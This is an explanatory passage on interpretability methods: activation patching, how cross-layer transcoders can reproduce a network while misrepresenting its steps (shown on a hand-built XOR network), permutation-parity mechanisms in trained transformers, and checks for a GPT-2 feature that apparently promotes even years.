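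In a toy example of this danger, a model has one value, p, that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones but affects nothing. Another value, q, is always 0 but would promote even numbers if it rose. A researcher looking for a parity direction chooses the diagonal between p and q, and copies the activation along it from an odd prompt into an even one. This changes (p, q) for the even prompt from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output now favours even numbers, as a parity rule would predict, even though q never changes in normal use.

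According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how often such dormant pathways affect real experiments. The study deliberately adds these pathways to a pretrained model to test methods for detecting them. The proposed swap between 1711 and 1712 is relatively safe because both activations occur naturally on almost identical prompts. Shifting the year's activation along a probe direction is riskier because that direction may mix parity with something else.

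Steering too strongly can also give misleading results. A model steered so hard that it wrote "12" over and over would appear to have a perfect preference for even numbers. When the Qwen feature was amplified, the usual checks for repeated words and very short answers found no broken text, even though the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Researchers should therefore report results at several strengths, stay close to the feature's normal range and read samples of the text.

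The sign of the steering direction also matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature matched a known one but pointed the opposite way. Steering in the wrong direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because the toy model's output could not go below zero.

When removing a component has little effect, other components may be compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this behaviour in a language model recalling facts, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across ordinary text, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete. Part of the cause is that removing a component often shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also points to earlier work on neurons that normally cancel part of another component's output and have less to cancel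 when that component is removed.

Features can also replace one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when they suppressed other groups of three features and 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions of similar overall effect.

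Even if removing Feature 399423 had no effect on the alternating lists, it could still be one of several features that do the same job. Researchers should repeat the test with all the features that have high even-minus-odd scores on those prompts, removing them first one at a time and then together.

A feature may also have more than one role. Arad and colleagues found a few features with high input and output scores, and these often promoted words that commonly appear next to the ones that activate them. For example, steering a feature associated with "contact" made the model write "lenses". Feature 399423 might similarly help complete contrasting phrases in prose and promote even numbers after odd ones in lists of years. It would then pass the first two tests in the table, and neither "parity feature" nor "contrast feature" would fully describe it.

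Passing both tests would still not confirm Goodfire's idea that the model treats odd and even as opposites. Copying the feature's activation from "The pros and" into the prompt about 1712 would not be a good test of this, because any increase in activation pushes the output towards even numbers, wherever the value comes from. Tracing what activates the feature in each setting would be more useful. If one earlier feature activates it both after "pros and" and after 1711, and removing that earlier feature makes it inactive in both, Goodfire's reading becomes much more plausible. If an odd-number feature activates it in one case and a phrase feature in the other, it probably has two separate functions.

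## Tests on models whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 chooses between years, so researchers can't check the CLT's account of Feature 399423 against a known answer. They can test their tools on simpler problems, either by training a model on a task that has only a few plausible algorithms or by setting a network's weights by hand. These tests check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's steps as well as its outputs.

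### Permutation parity

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies language models that learn to track objects as a series of permutations (shuffles) rearranges them. Some of these models compute a parity as an intermediate step.

A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. Turning ABC into BAC takes one swap, so it is odd. Turning ABC into BCA takes two: swapping A and B gives BAC, and swapping A and C then gives BCA. Every other way of reaching BCA also uses an even number of swaps. Of the six orders of three objects, three are even (ABC, BCA and CAB) and three are odd.

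Applying permutations one after another adds up their swaps, so the final order is odd when the series contains an odd number of odd permutations. This is the parity of a bit string with a 1 for each odd permutation and a 0 for each even one. Knowing this parity narrows the six possible orders to three.

Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the resulting order after every step. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms:

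- **The associative algorithm** combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The groups double in length with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Parity is not a separate step.
- **The parity-associative algorithm** first computes the parity of the whole series in a few early layers. It then works out the rest of the answer by combining groups, as in the associative algorithm.

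Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the permutations one at a time from left to right.

### How patching and probing separate the mechanisms

For the patching test, Li and colleagues took two series that differed only in their first permutation. They ran the model on one series and, at a chosen layer, replaced its activations at every position up to a chosen point with those from the other series. Then they measured how far the output moved towards the other series' answer.

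Given eight permutations, the associative algorithm combines the first two at position 2 after one layer, the first four at position 4 after two layers, and all eight at position 8 after three. To change the answer, the experimenter must therefore copy a stretch that doubles in length with each layer.

In a model that computes parity first, the result depends on whether the two final orders have the same parity. If they do, the stretch doubles as before. If they don't, copying only earlier positions after the early layers moves the output partly towards the other answer but leaves it with the wrong parity, because those layers have already carried the parity to the last position.

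| Test | Associative algorithm | Parity-associative algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching, final orders with the same parity | Required stretch doubles with each layer | Required stretch doubles with each layer |
| Patching, final orders with different parity | Required stretch doubles with each layer | Whole series required once the early layers have computed parity |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails, or succeeds only at the last layer | Succeeds from an early layer |
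| Early attention heads | No preference for odd permutations | Some attend mainly to odd permutations |

At about the second layer of the parity-associative models for three objects, a probe for the full order assigned a probability of about one third to the correct order. This would be expected if the activations contained the parity and nothing else about the order, because three of the six possible orders share each parity.

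Li and colleagues also scored each attention head by how consistently it gave more weight to odd permutations than to even ones across series of different lengths. For three objects, the highest score was 90% in a parity-associative model and 3% in an associative one. Such heads would help a model count odd permutations, but Li and colleagues do not work out how the model turns their output into a parity. They caution that a model could show all these signs and still differ from the idealised algorithm.

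A parity probe alone can misidentify the algorithm a model learned. One GPT-2 model, trained from scratch, learned the associative algorithm, yet its final-layer activations clearly separated odd orders from even ones. By that layer, the model had computed the full order, which determines its parity.

### What decides which mechanism a model learns

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training series and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below that level together. Parity-associative models stayed accurate on parity at longer lengths than they did on the order. The associative models usually stayed accurate on longer series than the parity-associative models did.

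The parity step is therefore the more robust part of the parity-associative mechanism, but it still works only for a limited range of string lengths. This is consistent with the theoretical result that parity becomes fragile in transformers as strings get longer.

Whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it from one to the other. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Model size made little difference.

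Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained a model to predict only the parity of the final order, it later learned the parity-associative algorithm. This was true even of pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm. When they first trained new models to predict the next item in series where certain permutations tended to occur together, the models always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random series did not have this effect.

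Two GPT-2 models can thus do the same task well even if only one computes parity as a separate step. A finding about parity in one trained model may not hold for another with the same architecture and data.

Li and colleagues didn't use sparse features. Training a CLT on one GPT-2 model of each kind would be a good test of whether CLTs can be used to tell the two kinds apart. The test would be demanding because the attention heads appear to do part of the parity computation, and a CLT replaces only the MLPs.

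### A two-step circuit that a CLT shows as one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested a CLT on a network whose every weight they had chosen. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
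- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Either e or f equals 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when they match. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and i is 1. If only one is true, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

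The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it did so with eight features in the first layer and none in the second:

| CLT features | What they detect | What they contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four in the first layer | Each matches one of the four inputs on which both XORs are true | The correct outputs for both layers |
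| Four others in the first layer | Each detects that one of the XORs is false | Values that cancel the corresponding outputs |
| All 32 in the second layer | Nothing, as they are never active | Nothing |

The CLT's features form a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to i. In the real network, i depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting that connection breaks the computation. A researcher who read only the CLT's features would conclude that the second layer computes nothing.

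Single-layer transcoders did better on the same network. Their second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h, and were active only when both XORs were true. The transcoders could not have used the CLT's shortcut, because their first-layer features can't contribute to the second layer's output.

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

A CLT's training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but not matching the model's intermediate steps. When both XORs are true, showing the real steps takes three active features (one for each XOR and one for their combination), while the lookup table takes only one.

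How a CLT penalizes writing to several layers also matters. Some CLTs keep a fixed number of the most active features, so an active feature can write to every later layer with no added penalty. Others, including the one in this experiment, use a penalty that grows with the length of the feature's joined decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of twelve layers, the joined vector has length √12, or about 3.5. Twelve separate features with the same activation, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 12.

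Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, which would remove this discount, but they had not tested it. A commenter who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of the same bias in language models

If CLTs favour shortcuts, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens, the same number Goodfire used. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained together under matching conditions had similar numbers of active features across layers.

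They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With single-layer transcoders, contributions to the most likely token built up steadily over the layers. With a CLT, nearly all of them came from the first two layers.

The single-layer transcoders and the CLT differed most on a memorised passage. In the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no similar features, which made it look as if the model had only memorised the text.

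This evidence doesn't prove that the CLT is wrong about Gemma 2. The verb features affect the output, but the single-layer transcoders may overstate their role in a passage that the model has memorised. A large number of early features doesn't prove that the CLT skips steps either, because a feature may write to many later layers when the model itself keeps the same information throughout.

Evidence from a larger model is also mixed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B that could divide 360 active features freely among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them on average, more than its low reconstruction error would seem to justify, which supports the prediction. But the largest share went to the middle of the model, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, and the last layer received only 0.9. The bias towards early layers appears real, but it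 didn't dominate as it did in GPT-2 Small.

### Objections to the XOR example

One commenter argued that the example would be more convincing if the CLT and the network disagreed on some new input, such as one with values other than +1 and −1. It is easy to see how they might. The following one-step formula gives the same i as the network on all 16 inputs:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

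Now let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. In the network, e is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1, whereas the one-step formula gives 0. The trained CLT's weights differ from this formula, but the example shows that two methods can agree on every training input and still give different results on other inputs.

Georg Lange replied that the proposed test was interesting but that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Both views have a point for parity, because correct predictions are enough to know which years GPT-2 will favour but not to know whether it computes parity.

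Another commenter pointed out that a single layer can compute this function and questioned whether it matters that the CLT found such a solution. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps. The same commenter thought the licence example might only show that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange agreed that it had missed a feature but argued that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. The toy model and the argument from the training loss support Lange's claim about the objective, but a single licence example can't establish how often such omissions happen in practice.

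Choosing the weights by hand also lets us know which algorithm the model uses. A trained network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and training doesn't tell us which. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that common tests of circuits and algorithms can accept more than one explanation of a small network trained on XOR.

### A dedicated feature for one repeated example

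A transcoder can also be unfaithful within a single layer, as with the dedicated feature Olah found in a transcoder for an absolute-value network. The network handles each input separately, using two neurons to compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without a repeated example, the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly.

In the repeated example, the first three values were 1 and the rest were 0. The dedicated feature produced all three outputs at once, and the ordinary features for those values stopped activating on this input. Whether a dedicated feature appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

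The dedicated feature produces the right outputs but computes them differently from the real network. Suppose it adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, this gives the correct values 1, 1, 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the real network raises only the first output, whereas the dedicated feature raises all three.

A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. For the first three values of the repeated input, the two Jacobians are:

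| | Sensitivity of y₁ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sensitivity of y₂ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sensitivity of y₃ to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real network | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dedicated feature | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

As a remedy, Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, so the method compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the dedicated feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

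The penalty might lead a transcoder to learn features that are barely active but have large weights, which would bring its Jacobian closer to the model's without making it more faithful. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because when a model spreads many features over the same neurons, its Jacobian includes side effects of that sharing, which a good explanation should leave out.

The comparison also has to be made one layer at a time. For the XOR network, the one-step formula has the same sensitivities to a, b, c and d as the full network whenever both XORs are true, so an end-to-end comparison would miss the shortcut on those inputs. Comparing the second layers would reveal it, because raising e raises i in the network, but the CLT has no active second-layer feature that could respond.

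*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied a Jacobian test to real models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely matched individual neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. They also varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

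In two public CLTs, features that wrote more strongly to later layers were less similar to any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature could differ from every individual neuron and still represent a real combination of them, so the result justifies testing such features but not dismissing them.

### Features that track a count without controlling it

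In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied a different failure. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the text these models generated was valid. They then trained SAEs on the output of each model's first layer.

The arithmetic language puts operators before the numbers they apply to, so after "plus 3 times 2" one more expression is needed. One SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed, which suggests that the model tracks how many expressions it still has to write.

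If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, changing it should have changed the length of the output. Menon and colleagues set the feature to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value. In their published examples, the model needed to write four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it wrote the correct number every time. Changing a feature for adjectives also had essentially no effect on the mix of words in the English sentences.

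The models could hardly have produced valid expressions without keeping some form of count, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean that they weren't counting. Other features may have contained the same information, or the SAE may have found a feature that only correlates with the count.

The SAE's settings strongly affected the results. For the arithmetic language, the model still wrote valid expressions 99.9% of the time when one type of SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations, but 0% of the time when the SAE used a different normalisation.

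Menon and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encourages features to have predictable effects. The term blends the features of two similar tokens and compares the model's resulting output with the same blend of its two original outputs. This produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Changing these features altered the model's sentences as expected, though large changes also made the sentences ungrammatical. The method produced no such features for the bracket and arithmetic languages, where counting depends on attention. Because the term favours features with roughly linear effects, it would probably be poor at finding a parity computation, which isn't linear.

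### What follows for Feature 399423

Goodfire found Feature 399423 with a CLT, the kind of tool that failed on the XOR network. This CLT used plain ReLU activations and averaged 79 active features across twelve layers, or fewer than seven per layer. Any pressure towards shortcuts could therefore have affected it, so finding a lookup in the CLT doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses one.

For instance, GPT-2 might mark in layer 8 that the context calls for an opposite, then combine this in layer 10 with the fact that the start year is odd to promote even numbers. A CLT could merge both steps into one layer 8 feature that promotes even numbers directly. If the CLT may have merged two steps in this way, the direct effect of Feature 399423 on even numbers is much weaker evidence against a general operation for opposites than it seemed.

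This feature could hide only a limited amount. If it is in layer 8, as its number suggests, it can write only to the last four layers, whereas the shortcuts that most worry Lange and colleagues start in the first layers and skip most of the model. Earlier parts of the attribution graph, which trace how information about 1711 reaches the feature, may be more vulnerable to those shortcuts.

Olah's result applies more naturally to other features in the study. Goodfire says that some of them, such as the one active only for start year 11, look like lookups for special cases. A sparse tool could create such features even if GPT-2 handles all years the same way. This is not a good explanation of feature 399423, which is active in too many different contexts.

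Barez and colleagues recommend checking a CLT on the specific model and task before drawing strong conclusions from its circuits. Three checks would be useful here:

- Run the same sweep with single-layer transcoders. If one feature marks odd years or contrast and a later one promotes even numbers, the CLT may have merged two steps.
- Compare the feature's encoder and decoder vectors with GPT-2's neurons. A close match to one neuron would make it much less likely that the CLT invented the feature.
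- Remove the feature's layer 8 contribution from the inputs to later MLPs while leaving it in the final total. If those MLPs then stop promoting even numbers, they were using the result from layer 8 as an intermediate step. If they continue, they are probably working in parallel, as the CLT implies.

### How far toy results extend

The XOR network proves that a CLT can reproduce a model perfectly and still give the wrong account of its steps, but it can't show how often this happens in a language model. The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs very few features. Ordinary text is so varied that lookup tables may be impractical for most tasks, and the CLT would then probably have to represent intermediate steps. This argument is weaker for the greater-than task, which has only about a hundred start years, while Goodfire's CLT has nearly 590,000 features.

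The toy networks also lack attention, and each intermediate value in the XOR network has its own direction. In a language model, features overlap and several parts may contribute to the same result. This could create failures that the toy models don't have, but could also make some of their failures rarer. The permutation models show that GPT-2's architecture can learn a separate parity step when a task rewards it, but not that training on ordinary text produces one.

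In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of these neurons are easy to interpret, and together they give researchers a known set of units to compare with a tool's features.

A transcoder with the correct number of features, and the correct number active, reproduced one layer's output with an error of about 1%. But the average similarity between the vector each neuron adds to the output and the closest transcoder vector was only 0.71, where 1 would be an exact match. An SAE did worse, at 0.47. So even in a model designed to suit the transcoder, it reproduced the output almost perfectly without fully recovering the model's own units. The experiment covered only single-layer tools, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison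 with a CLT.
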